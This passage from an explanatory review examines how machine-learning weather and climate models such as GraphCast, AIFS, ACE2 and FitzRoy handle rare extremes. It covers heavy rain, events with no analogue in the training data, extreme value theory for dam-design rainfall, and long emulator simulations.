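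Sun and colleagues also calculated which parts of the input map affect the rain forecast for Dubai six hours later. GraphCast's forecast depended mainly on nearby conditions but was slightly sensitive to places all over the world, and the AIFS was sensitive to a wide band of latitudes. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity to distant places may help the models learn from distant storms. As they acknowledge, translocation doesn't require it, since a network that shares weights across locations can learn from a storm in Florida even if conditions there don't affect its forecast for Dubai.

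The Dubai storm shows that a learned model can forecast twice the local maximum, but one storm can't show how often this works. For the July 2021 rainstorm in Henan, China, Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES but forecast too little of it. For the five wettest midlatitude storms of 2020–2023, which reached 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained heavier storms. Choosing storms for their high totals makes any forecast look too low, but a shortfall this large suggests that having similar storms in the training data isn't enough for an accurate forecast. The published version, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), also attributes the poor forecasts of the heaviest rain partly to its rarity and partly to smoothing.

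### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

Giving rare events more weight in training can't help if the data contain none. Both studies therefore suggest adding extremes simulated by physics-based models. Researchers could test this with the cyclone experiment by adding simulated Category 5 storms to the reduced training data and seeing whether the forecasts recover.

A physics-based model would take a very long time to produce enough rare events by chance, but rare-event sampling can speed this up. Suppose a heatwave has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any summer, so 1,000 simulated summers contain about one. Researchers can pause the simulations three times during the summer, each time keeping the tenth that seem most likely to lead to the heatwave and making ten slightly different copies of each. In the ideal case, all 1,000 final summers contain the heatwave. Researchers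 then count each one as a thousandth of an ordinary summer, which gives the correct 1-in-1,000 chance.

The hard part of rare event sampling is predicting early which simulations are likely to produce extremes, and a fast learned model can help. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combined a learned emulator with this kind of sampling in the climate model PlaSim. The physics-based model still simulates the extremes, so a poor prediction from the emulator wastes computing time but doesn't make the simulated heatwave unphysical.

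Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for small changes to its initial state that would have made it worse. Their method needs a differentiable weather model to calculate how each initial change affects the result. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, until it turned west towards the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar cases for four other Atlantic hurricanes and list training data among the possible uses. The method does not by itself give the probability of such a storm, and the storms are only as realistic as the model that simulates them.

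Adding only the simulations that produced an extreme event would create a new bias. A model trained on them would learn that such starting conditions nearly always lead to an extreme, and it would forecast too many. The training data would also need the simulations that started the same way but did not produce an extreme. The cyclone experiment had the opposite problem near 988 hPa, where the training data included only storms that stopped strengthening.

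Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the remedies that remain largely untested. Such training would also make learned models more dependent on physics-based ones, which already supply their training data and usually their starting states. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, the learned models will suffer too.

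### Extremes with no analogue anywhere

Models are most likely to underestimate events that have no counterpart of similar strength and dynamics anywhere in the training data. A heat record in Denmark probably has one, but a heat record in Kuwait may not, because few places on Earth are hotter. The strongest tropical cyclones and the heaviest rainstorms of each type are at risk for the same reason. The counterpart must also have the right cause, since deep midlatitude storms in the training data did not improve FourCastNet's forecasts of tropical cyclones. The local record is therefore a poor guide to whether a global model will forecast an event well, and it is more useful to search all the training data for storms or heatwaves of the same kind.

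This conclusion is strongest for tropical cyclones, the only extremes that Sun and colleagues removed from a weather model's training data. They leave open whether a model could learn other kinds, such as severe heat, from milder examples. The learned ensembles' good forecasts of cold far beyond the local record don't settle this, because much colder air was usually present elsewhere in the archive. A later section covers how learned models respond to a globally warmer atmosphere, which will produce more events without an analogue.

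## Why heavy rain is the harder case

Machine-learning models can forecast too little rain even in familiar kinds of storm, as GraphCast did for the wettest midlatitude storms of recent years. This is partly because the models smooth their forecasts, but also because rain falls in patches smaller than their grid cells and the usual training data contain too little heavy rain. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts for particular dates, and a little comes from the rain statistics of multi-year simulations.

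### Mostly zero, with a long tail

Temperature changes gradually from one town to the next, and its values at any one place cluster around an average. But most hours have no rain, most wet hours bring only a little, and a few storms can supply a large share of the year's total.

In the earlier example of a 50 mm storm that will hit one of five districts, the mean for each district is 10 mm, but the median is zero. A model trained to minimise average absolute error, such as FuXi, should therefore forecast a dry day until the chance of rain passes 50%. For temperature, the mean and median are usually close, so the choice of error measure matters much less.

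As with temperature, a model that slightly underestimates rain amounts can greatly underestimate how often heavy rain falls. Suppose that rain on wet days averages 10 mm and follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra millimetre cuts the chance of exceeding an amount by a constant factor. Then at least 50 mm falls on about one wet day in 150, and at least 100 mm on one in 22,000. A model whose totals are all 20% too low forecasts 50 mm about 3.5 times too rarely and 100 mm about 12 times. Real rain often has a heavier tail, so the error in frequency grows more slowly with the amount.

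Rain falls when moist air rises, its vapour condenses, and the droplets grow heavy enough. In a thunderstorm, much of this happens in updraughts a few kilometres wide. Physics-based models step wind, temperature and humidity forward in time, but not rain (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026, *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*). They calculate rain from the other variables with simplified formulas. A forecast can therefore get the amount of rain wrong even when it gets the large-scale weather right.

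### How averaging over a grid cell lowers the peak

A GraphCast grid cell is about 28 km wide and covers about 780 km². Suppose a storm drops 100 mm on a core 10 km square and 10 mm on the rest of the cell. A perfect forecast for the cell would be its average, about 21 mm, while a gauge under the core would measure 100 mm. On a 1.5° grid, which researchers often use to compare models, cells are about 170 km wide at the equator, and the same core adds only about 0.35 mm to the cell's average. Averaging affects temperature much less, because on flat land it may vary by only a degree or two across a 28 km cell on a hot afternoon.

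Researchers who check a global model against rain gauges need to separate the effect of cell size from other errors. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) did this for GraphCast and HRRR, an American physics-based model with a 3 km grid. It compared 973 forecasts with six-hour rain totals at automated weather stations across the United States. HRRR forecast heavy rain about as often as the gauges measured it, and GraphCast forecast it much less often. When Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR's rain over areas of 21 by 27 km, about the size of a GraphCast cell, heavy rain became less frequent, but the drop was much smaller than GraphCast's shortfall.

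Cell size therefore explains only part of GraphCast's shortfall. Loveday and Hertneky attribute part of it to the smoothness of GraphCast's forecasts. The ERA5 training data could also contribute, since it has too little rain over the United States.

### Errors in ERA5 and other rain data

ERA5's rain comes mostly from short forecasts by an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model, run on a 31 km grid, and over most of the world no gauge or radar data correct these forecasts. Machine-learning models trained on ERA5 therefore inherit that model's rain errors.

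*Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari, 2026) reports that ERA5 has too few very heavy local rain totals compared with weather stations, particularly in the tropics. After averaging to a 2° grid, the shortfall over land was slight, and ERA5 agreed reasonably well with satellite and gauge data. This suggests that much of the shortfall is at small scales, where flash floods happen.

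The agreement at coarse scales may arise partly because pooling all land areas lets errors in different places cancel out. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) found that ERA5 often differs substantially from satellite estimates even on a 2.8° grid. In the tropics, the location and timing of rain in ERA5 largely matched the satellite estimates, but the heaviest rates were missing.

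Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their study of records because ERA5's rain has regional biases and depends strongly on resolution. The dependence on resolution would have distorted any count of rain records. A forecast on a 9 km grid has higher local peaks than an average over 31 km, so it could break ERA5's records even if the rain were no heavier.

The alternatives to ERA5 also have faults. A gauge measures rain well at one spot, but many regions have few gauges, and Africa's network is shrinking. Ground radar covers only some countries. IMERG, a satellite product from the American and Japanese space agencies, covers most of the world every half hour, but Yuval and colleagues warn that its calibration can make light rain too light and heavy rain too heavy. *Video Diffusion for Satellite-based High-Dynamical-Fidelity Precipitation (HiDFiP) Field Generation* (2026) found a mismatch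 between IMERG and American radar data in the heaviest rain. The same forecast can therefore have too little heavy rain when checked against one dataset and enough when checked against another. The products agree better over larger areas and longer periods, which are less relevant to flash floods.

### Training on satellite rain

Yuval and colleagues trained a version of Google's NeuralGCM on IMERG satellite-based rain data for 2001–2018, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the training loss. NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale flow with physical equations and uses a neural network for small-scale processes. Its 50-member ensemble forecasts for 2020 were more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all 15 forecast days, including for the probability of rain above the 95th percentile.

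The comparison used IMERG as the reference, which gave NeuralGCM an advantage because it had trained on that dataset. NeuralGCM also scored better on daily rain when the reference was the Global Precipitation Climatology Project (GPCP), a dataset it had not trained on. But its grid cells are about 310 km wide, so the result doesn't show how well it predicts local downpours. After day seven, its probabilities of heavy rain were less accurate than those based on past rain statistics alone.

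In 20-year simulations, the same model's error for the wettest day of the year on land was 38–54% smaller than the errors of three physics-based climate models. Over the globe, its difference from IMERG was only 25% larger than GPCP's. The model still produced too few of the most extreme daily totals in the tropics. This shortfall shrank when Yuval and colleagues averaged the rain over cells twice as wide, which suggests that the missing extremes were mostly confined to single cells.

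Another model trained on IMERG had a similar weakness. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations to Generate Accurate Precipitation* (2026) examined the highest one-day totals around Indonesia and its neighbours, one of the rainiest regions on Earth. The most extreme rain covered a smaller area in the learned model and in ERA5 than in IMERG. In two case studies, a typhoon and a Brazilian flood, the learned model matched the overall rain pattern better than ERA5 did, but ERA5 was slightly better in the highest intensity class.

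The most direct test of the training data is *Assessment of high-resolution physical and AI-based precipitation forecasts in the Ecuadorian Tropics* (Iza-Wong, Moldovan and colleagues, 2026), which compared ECMWF's standard AIFS with versions trained on IMERG and on MSWEP, a dataset that blends several sources. It checked forecasts up to ten days ahead against 30 Ecuadorian weather stations for 2023–2024. The IMERG and MSWEP versions had the smallest bias and the best scores, and the IMERG version was best overall. GraphCast was the worst of all the models.

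A physics-based model with a 4 km grid was nevertheless the best at identifying extreme rain. In every model, the ratio of forecast to observed events fell as the threshold rose from the 90th to the 99th percentile. Better training data therefore seem to improve forecasts of typical rainfall more than forecasts of the peaks, although 30 stations are a small sample.

### Single forecasts against physics-based models

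In most comparisons, learned models have smaller typical errors on rain but no clear advantage on heavy rain. The critical success index, a common score for heavy rain, is the number of correctly forecast events divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. The table lists results that Messori and colleagues collected in their review.

| Test | Typical error or placement | Heavy rain |
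|---|---|---|
| AIFS over China, 1–5 days ahead | Smaller errors than the IFS | Best model depends on the score |
| GraphCast over Bangladesh, 1–3 days ahead | Smallest errors, highest correlation | Lower critical success index and more false alarms than ECMWF's and the American model |
| GraphCast in the Henan flood, July 2021 | Better location and timing than HRES | Too little rain, HRES closer |
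| FuXi with added 1 km detail, over China | Better than HRES | Both too low for the most intense rain |
| FuXi-Extreme, worldwide | Not compared here | Better than HRES and FuXi |

In Bangladesh, a larger share of GraphCast's heavy-rain forecasts were false alarms, so it must have put some of its heavy rain in the wrong places or on the wrong days. Forecasting too little heavy rain doesn't fully explain this result, because a model with only that fault would raise few false alarms.

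*Evaluation of precipitation forecasting base on GraphCast over mainland China* (2025) found GraphCast more accurate than ECMWF's model for precipitation totals over one to three days, using two years of data from 2,393 stations. That comparison used typical errors, which mostly reflect ordinary rain. Learned models underestimated the rain from typhoons over East Asia, according to Messori and colleagues.

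The Henan flood shows that rain forecasts can go wrong even when the large-scale weather is right. The storm broke China's national record for rain in one hour. GraphCast and FuXi both captured its main causes: strong high pressure over the western Pacific, a distant typhoon, and moist air converging on the region. But GraphCast's rain totals were too low, even in forecasts that started when the rain did. The error probably arose in predicting how much rain those conditions would produce.

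An experiment on the floods in northern China in July 2023 is consistent with this. Researchers used large-scale weather forecasts from Pangu-Weather, which doesn't forecast rain, to drive a regional physics-based model. Its forecasts of areas with more than 400 mm of rain were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the large-scale weather came from the American global model.

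### Why the scoring method changes the ranking

Loveday and Hertneky also show how much the ranking of two models can depend on the scoring method. They first compared each station's rain with the forecast for the nearest grid point, using the threshold-weighted CRPS for rain above the local 99th percentile. GraphCast forecast heavy rain far too rarely but still beat HRRR at every lead time up to 48 hours, because HRRR incurred the double penalty for forecasting storms in slightly the wrong places.

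They then treated all the forecast values around each station as equally likely outcomes, using areas of about the same size for both models. This is closer to how a forecaster reads a rain map. With this method, HRRR did better on heavy rain at short lead times but not at longer ones. Its early advantage may come from the radar data used to start its forecasts. The thresholds came from ERA5, which is too dry over the United States, so the test probably covered less extreme rain than the 99th percentile suggests.

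The choice of grid also matters in the study by Biegert and colleagues, where GraphCast outperformed HRES on monthly records. For rain, its advantage was largest at short lead times. But the 14,417 rain records come from ERA5 on a 1.5° grid, so they are averages over areas up to about 170 km wide. The result shows that GraphCast's forecasts contain useful information about large-scale rain, but because they were recalibrated, it doesn't show that GraphCast's original totals are high enough.

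### Atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the extreme rain on coasts such as those of California, Chile and New Zealand. In *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events*, Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) compared daily rain forecasts from GraphCast and the AIFS with those from the American physics-based model GFS and the average of its ensemble, using IMERG as the reference.

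The learned models located heavy rain better than the physics-based forecasts at every lead time. They also produced moderate to heavy rain more often than it occurs in the IMERG data. Where IMERG's rain exceeded the local 95th percentile, the learned models forecast too much rain a day ahead, about the right amount at days seven to eight, and too little by day ten. The physics-based forecasts had too little rain in those places at every lead time. So learned models don't always underestimate heavy rain, and whether they forecast too much or too little can depend on lead time.

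The size of the learned models' lead is doubtful. A day ahead, their forecasts had correlations above 0.70 with observed rain, while the physics-based models' correlations were no higher than about 0.13. Other studies have found much higher values for physics-based models. In *West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026), for example, the IFS had a correlation of 0.63 with readings from 526 gauges three days ahead, for six-hour totals, which are harder to predict than daily ones. The GFS produced about the right distribution of rain amounts a day ahead despite having almost no correlation with the observations. This could mean that its data were misaligned with the observations in time or place, although Vicens-Miquel and colleagues don't suggest this.

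### Finer grids and radar

One remedy is to add detail to a global forecast or use a finer grid. FuXi-Extreme uses a diffusion model to restore the detail that FuXi smooths away. Another diffusion model turns Pangu-Weather forecasts into 4 km rain maps and beat the GFS in several cases of extreme rain. It also produces an ensemble, but its developers did not compare its probabilities with those of a physics-based model.

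A finer grid doesn't necessarily reduce the typical error. For forecasts three days ahead, *West-WRF AI 2-km* reports typical errors of 2.54 mm for its 2 km learned model and 2.52 mm for the 6 km version. Both had smaller errors than the IFS (2.79 mm) and a 3 km physics-based model (3.03 mm). These figures average over all winter weather, so they give little information about the heaviest rain.

Models that forecast rain only a few hours ahead, called nowcasting models, can learn directly from radar and so avoid ERA5's errors. Messori and colleagues report that, in Taiwan, a learned nowcasting model did better than a frequently updated physics-based model in cases of heavy rain. But according to Sener and colleagues, forecasts from earlier radar models often became unrealistically smooth as the lead time increased.

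Ensemble nowcasts can still slightly underestimate the heaviest rain. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) found this for its model, and found that the ensemble average underestimated heavy rain too. The model's developers point out that a heavy shower is more likely to weaken than to get heavier, so an average forecast will usually be too low for a shower that stays heavy.

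Sener and colleagues extended rain forecasts trained on radar to 24 hours with FitzRoy, a model for the United States. They first trained a diffusion model to generate realistic rain maps. Then they had it generate several maps for the same situation, ranked them against the rain that fell, and adjusted the model to produce more maps like the best ones. Maps ranked higher if they put rain in roughly the right place and forecast each intensity as often as it occurred. The second criterion directly discourages underestimating heavy rain.

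On forecasts from August 2024 onwards, FitzRoy matched or beat the physics-based and learned models on nearly every measure, though its lead over the best American ensemble was often small. It predicted heavy rain slightly too often. The control run of ECMWF's ensemble, which starts from the undisturbed analysis, and the American weather service's blend of models both predicted heavy rain far too rarely.

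For the deadly floods in the Texas Hill Country on 4 July 2025, FitzRoy forecast extreme rain 19 hours ahead and slightly overestimated the total, while HRRR did poorly even six hours ahead. FitzRoy also forecast extreme totals 18 to 20 hours before the Missouri floods of July 2026, about two years after its training data ended. Two disasters chosen by the developers are weak evidence on their own, but the frequency results over the whole test period support the same conclusion. FitzRoy takes the American blend of forecasts as an input, so it isn't a replacement for physics-based models.

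### Few tests of ensembles

Ensembles should help most with rain, because a single forecast can't express a 20% chance of 50 mm. But Messori and colleagues note that most published comparisons use single forecasts, and the two October 2026 studies that tested machine-learning ensembles on record-breaking events covered only heat, cold and wind.

The broadest test in 2026 covered Africa. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared GraphCast, GenCast and FGN with the IFS ensemble against three rain datasets, including IMERG. They recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way and scored them on data not used for the recalibration. The learned models' CRPS was typically about 5% better than the IFS ensemble's. The learned models did better in wet regions, and the IFS did better in dry highlands, where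 its finer grid represents the mountains better. After recalibration, GraphCast, which issues a single forecast, did about as well as FGN overall, but FGN was better at longer lead times.

This is encouraging for ordinary rain but is weak evidence about extremes. The CRPS mostly reflects light rain because heavy rain is rare, and recalibration hides any tendency of the models to predict too little rain. Nath and colleagues also tested the learned models on some years that Google had used to fine-tune them, which may have slightly improved the models' scores.

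### Physics-based models also get heavy rain wrong

The physics-based models used as benchmarks often produce too little heavy rain. Bouabid and colleagues compared daily rain over land on a common 2° grid. MPI-ESM1-2-LR, a coarse physics-based climate model, produced too few days of heavy rain, while a version of the climate model CESM with a grid of about 0.25° produced too many. Over China, ECMWF's forecasting model has tended to produce too much light and moderate rain and too little heavy rain, because of its grid and its formulas for thunderstorms.

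Models with cells of a few kilometres can simulate thunderstorms without most of those formulas. But an updraught may be only one or two cells wide, and the simulated storms can be too small and too intense. Yuval and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's distribution of tropical rain matched IMERG's more closely than did that of X-SHiELD, a global physics-based model fine enough to simulate individual storm systems. However, they had only one year of X-SHiELD data.

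Kilometre-scale models still produce some of the best results on heavy rain, including HRRR's at American gauges and the 4 km model's in Ecuador. However, Nath and colleagues point out that many African forecasting centres lack the computing power for physics-based models fine enough to represent local weather. For those centres, the practical alternative to a learned model is often a coarse physics-based model, which may also produce too little heavy rain.

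## Rare events in very long simulated climates

The designers of a large dam may need to know how much rain falls in a storm that comes once in 10,000 years on average. A rain gauge that has run for a century has only a 1% chance of having measured one. Storms this rare matter because there are so many dams. The United States has more than 16,000 whose failure would probably kill people, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of rain beyond its design, such rain would fall at an average of 1.6 of them a year.

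Climate emulators offer a way around the short record because they can simulate thousands of years of today's weather in days. For this to work, the simulated storms must come as often as real ones. Training doesn't directly teach emulators how often storms should occur, because most learn by reducing their errors over a few simulated days, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* points out.

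### Fitting a curve to the tail

Statisticians extend a short record with extreme value theory, which describes the form that the far tail of most distributions approaches. One method takes the highest value of each year and fits the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(yearly maximum ≤ *x*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the position of the curve, σ its width and ξ the shape of its tail. The other method keeps every value above a high threshold *u*, whichever year it comes from, and fits the generalised Pareto distribution:

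P(value > *x*, given that it is > *u*) = [1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/*s*]^(−1/ξ)

The width is now *s*, and ξ has the same meaning as before. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a maximum, *s*/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is zero, each extra millimetre or degree cuts the chance by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with no maximum, and each extra millimetre or degree cuts the chance by a smaller factor than the one before. For temperature, ξ is usually negative, while most earlier studies of rain found it positive.

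For the town whose hottest day of the year averages 35 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a curve with a shape of −0.2 gives a 100-year level of 39.9 °C, close to the 39.7 °C from the bell-shaped curve. The curve with a shape of −0.2 also has an upper limit of 43.7 °C.

The shape has little effect on common extremes but a very large effect on rare ones. Suppose daily rain exceeds 100 mm once in ten years on average, and *s* is 20 mm.

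| Shape ξ | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 100,000-year level | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 141 mm | 174 mm | 220 mm | 300 mm |
| 0 | 146 mm | 192 mm | 284 mm | none |
| 0.1 | 152 mm | 217 mm | 402 mm | none |

These three curves would be hard to distinguish with a century of data, because they differ by only 11 mm at the 100-year level. At the 100,000-year level they differ by 182 mm. The theory is also exact only for infinitely long blocks of time or an infinitely high threshold. A higher threshold makes the fit represent the far tail better but leaves fewer values to fit.

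### Probable maximum precipitation

American engineers have avoided this problem for more than 75 years by designing dams and nuclear plants for the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally defined as the most rain that could fall over an area in a given time. To estimate it, meteorologists take the largest storms on record, judge where else each could have struck, raise its moisture to the highest plausible level and adjust for mountains. This method doesn't estimate how likely that much rain is. National work on these estimates stopped in 1999, and some regions have had no update in more than 60 years, according to the National Academies.

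The National Academies' committee proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as the depth of rain that has an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year, for a stated climate period. In the long run, the estimates would come from very large sets of simulations by kilometre-scale climate models, once an evaluation project had found the models good enough. A federal law, 15 U.S.C. § 8562, calls for a plan to update the estimates within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that, accounting for climate change.

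The shape parameter is directly relevant to the change of definition because a negative value gives the fitted curve a maximum that engineers could in principle design for. With a positive value there is no maximum, so they can only choose a probability.

### Ten thousand years from ACE2

The committee expected the new approach to take years to develop. Less than two years later, Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, simulated 10,560 years of weather with the version of ACE2 trained on ERA5. They started 12 runs, one from the first day of each month of 2001, and in each run repeated the observed sea temperatures and other external conditions of 2001–2022 forty times. Each run covered 880 years and took about 36 hours on one graphics chip. They studied daily rain and daily maximum temperature in every grid cell of the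 contiguous United States, where each cell is about 100 km wide.

A simulation this long contains about ten 1-in-1,000-year events in each cell, so Paciorek and Cooley could check the fitted curves against the simulated extremes. For rain, the threshold method matched them well if it used no more than the 499 wettest days. The usual method, fitting a curve to yearly maxima, gave levels far too high where rain is heaviest, because a single year is too short a block for rain. On a hurricane coast, for example, the wettest day of one year may come from a hurricane and that of the next from an ordinary thunderstorm, and a curve fitted to both can have too heavy a tail. Blocks of five years or more removed the bias. For temperature, both methods worked.

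With the 499 wettest days, the shape estimate for rain was negative in 56% of grid cells. The estimate fell as the threshold rose. This may be why earlier work found positive values, since short records forced researchers to use low thresholds, which included storms unlike the most extreme ones. An earlier study of 1,750 years from a physics-based regional model found the same decline, so it isn't unique to emulators.

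The other explanation, which Paciorek and Cooley also raise, is that ACE2's rain has a lighter tail than real rain. This is plausible because ACE2 is known to smooth its weather maps, and the heaviest local rain is too rare in ERA5, as the previous section described. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce negative shape parameters.

The long simulation makes the estimates precise. The standard error was almost always below 5% of the estimate for temperature and generally below 15% for rain, except for 1-in-a-million-year rain in the cells with the heaviest tails. But these errors reflect only chance variation in ACE2's own weather, not differences between ACE2 and the real atmosphere. The simulation also repeated the same 22 years of sea temperatures 480 times, so it leaves out any storm that needs a different ocean pattern.

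Paciorek and Cooley say that their results depend on ACE2 mimicking real weather, which they did not test in depth. It has had little testing in practical use either. In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by June 2026 and found only two that had used it in a concrete application.

### Passing the old maximum is easy

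In the full 10,560-year simulation, the highest rain and temperature in each place were generally above the highest in 83 years of ERA5, so ACE2 can exceed the largest values it was trained on. This is only weak evidence of how often ACE2 produces extremes, because a much longer run has more chances to set a record. If ACE2's weather had exactly the same distribution as ERA5's, its maximum would be higher than ERA5's in more than 99% of places.

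If ACE2 exceeded ERA5's maximum a tenth as often as it should, once in 830 years instead of once in 83, the simulation would still exceed it about 13 times in a typical place. A map of the maxima would still show higher values for ACE2 nearly everywhere, even though the simulation's 1-in-1,000-year storm would really be a 1-in-100-year storm. Comparing periods of similar length is more informative, and the shortest stretch of simulation that Paciorek and Cooley examined had maxima roughly in line with ERA5's. That comparison can't test events much rarer than those in ERA5's record.

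A direct test needs a climate in which the true frequencies are known. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based model fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. It trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim's weather, ran the emulator for 50,000 summers too, and compared week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest. The emulator got both the average and the variability of the heat wrong, and its return periods were wrong even for heatwaves that come about once a decade. For France, its return period was correct at about 2,000 years, but only because its return-period curve happened to cross PlaSim's there. ACE2 is a different emulator and could do better. The tested emulator's short-range forecasts were good enough for another use, described below, so skill over days does not guarantee the right frequencies.

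Scores for the whole distribution can miss such errors because the tail holds little of the probability. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) therefore compared extreme values separately. The emulator's extremes were mostly within 10% of those in the climate model it imitates, and rain was the least accurate. In the previous section's rain example, totals that are 10% too low would make a 100 mm day occur a third as often as it should.

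Matching the historical record is also weak evidence that an emulator will be reliable outside its training years. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) ran eight emulators using observed sea temperatures and sea ice. One reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only in the years it was trained on.

### ACE2 on ordinary extremes

ACE2 does well on extremes that occur every year. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang (2026) ran it ten times through 1880–2020 with observed sea temperatures. Over land in 1990–2019, its thresholds for the hottest 1% of summer days and the coldest 1% of winter days, measured as departures from normal, were within 4% of ERA5's. ACE2 also produced about the right number of days above fixed thresholds from 25 to 35 °C in 2001–2010, a decade missing from its training data,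 though the match was looser at higher thresholds.

A second version of ACE2 was trained on output from a physics-based model, SHiELD, which has 1.2 to 3.2 times as many of these hot days as ERA5. The emulator reproduced this excess. An emulator can therefore produce extremes too often or too rarely, depending on its training data.

Gan Zhang also found that ACE2 does not track soil moisture, which might matter more for the rarest heat. Dry soil cools the air less through evaporation, so a drought makes a later heatwave hotter. In ERA5, rain still affects evaporation two to four weeks later, but the ACE2 models retained only about a fifth of this link in summer. If the worst heatwaves depend on dried-out soil, ACE2 could match the hottest 1% of days and still make a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave too rare. Nobody has yet measured how much this affects ACE2's rarest heatwaves.

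### Forecast models left to run

Most learned models built for forecasting fail when run for simulated years, but some can do it. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) ran eight learned models for two simulated years each. FourCastNet reached impossible values in about ten days and GraphCast in about a year, while Pangu-Weather settled into a state without seasons. Aurora, SFNO (a network design that ACE2 also uses) and DLESyM, a small model made for climate simulation, kept a realistic seasonal cycle.

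Lehmann and colleagues ran these three for ten years from January 2021 and compared the first four years with ERA5 in five regions. They counted a day as hot if the region's highest temperature was in the top tenth of 1990–2019 values for that time of year, and as cold if its lowest temperature was in the bottom tenth. Each cell of the table gives the number of hot days, then cold days, out of 1,461.

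| Region | ERA5 | Aurora | SFNO | DLESyM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Europe | 273 / 81 | 115 / 38 | 364 / 51 | 130 / 18 |
| Western US | 233 / 103 | 166 / 4 | 478 / 18 | 16 / 11 |
| East Asia | 299 / 94 | 130 / 212 | 469 / 8 | 38 / 29 |
| South-east Australia | 143 / 130 | 147 / 64 | 36 / 235 | 237 / 3 |
| Amazon | 237 / 124 | 8 / 127 | 2 / 1,177 | 116 / 0 |

The models had too few extreme days in 21 of the 30 comparisons. DLESyM had too few in nine of its ten, Aurora in seven and SFNO in five. Some of the errors are large shifts in the average climate and have little to do with the tail of the distribution. For example, SFNO simulated 1,177 cold days and two hot days in the Amazon.

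A bias towards the past climate can't explain the whole pattern. A model that simulated the 1990–2019 climate with the right variability would have about 146 hot days and 146 cold days in every region. This bias might explain many of the missing hot days, since ERA5 mostly had more than 146. But 12 of the 15 cold counts are also below 146. In some regions the simulated temperatures must vary too little, and in others, such as Australia in DLESyM, the average is too warm.

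The test used only one run per model, and it measured events that happen one day in ten, which are weak evidence about 1-in-1,000-year heat. DLESyM's grid cells are also about four times as wide as ERA5's, which by itself lowers a region's highest temperatures and raises its lowest.

ACE2 probably did better in Gan Zhang's test partly because it received observed sea temperatures throughout, which keep its climate close to the real one. Aurora and SFNO ran without them. The fact that one emulator performs well therefore doesn't mean another will, even when both are stable.

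### Finer detail, pooled over the globe

A grid of 100 km is too coarse to represent the rain that threatens most dams. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, which combines a relative of ACE2 with a diffusion model that adds detail down to 3 km. Both parts were trained on the same nine years of output from X-SHiELD, the fine-scale physics-based model, and simulating a year takes about 0.3% of the energy X-SHiELD uses. In a tenth year, not used in training, the distributions of rain, wind and pressure closely matched X-SHiELD's out to the 99.9999th percentile.

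At a single place, a one-in-a-million six-hour value occurs about once in 700 years. But Kwa and colleagues pooled every place between 65°S and 65°N over a single year, so regional errors can cancel out, and the highest values come mostly from the stormiest places. At Senj, a Croatian town known for its violent Bora winds, simulated winds from the two main directions were about 15% too low. The match with X-SHiELD also doesn't show that X-SHiELD is accurate, since it may have the wrong number of extremes.

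### Huge ensembles

Another way to get thousands of simulated years is to run many short forecasts. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) made 7,424 fifteen-day forecasts for each day of summer 2023, using 29 separately trained networks with 256 starting states each. The forecasts total 28,050 simulated years. The researchers chose 7,424 because it takes about 7,000 samples from a bell-shaped distribution to get one that is four standard deviations from the average.

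Every forecast starts from the weather of one summer, the hottest on record at the time, so the forecasts don't amount to 28,050 independent years. They can show how hot Kansas City might have become in late August, given the weather ten days earlier, but not the temperature it reaches once in 10,000 years.

Estimates from a small ensemble depend heavily on chance. In a forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members predicted extreme heat, a 17% chance, but a different draw of 58 could easily have given from 8.6% to 28%. With all 7,424 members, the chance was 18%, with a range of 17.1% to 18.9%. Mahesh and colleagues needed about 7,000 members to estimate the 99.9th percentile of average land temperature without bias, or 3,000 if they fitted an extreme-value curve. Smaller ensembles gave estimates that were too low.

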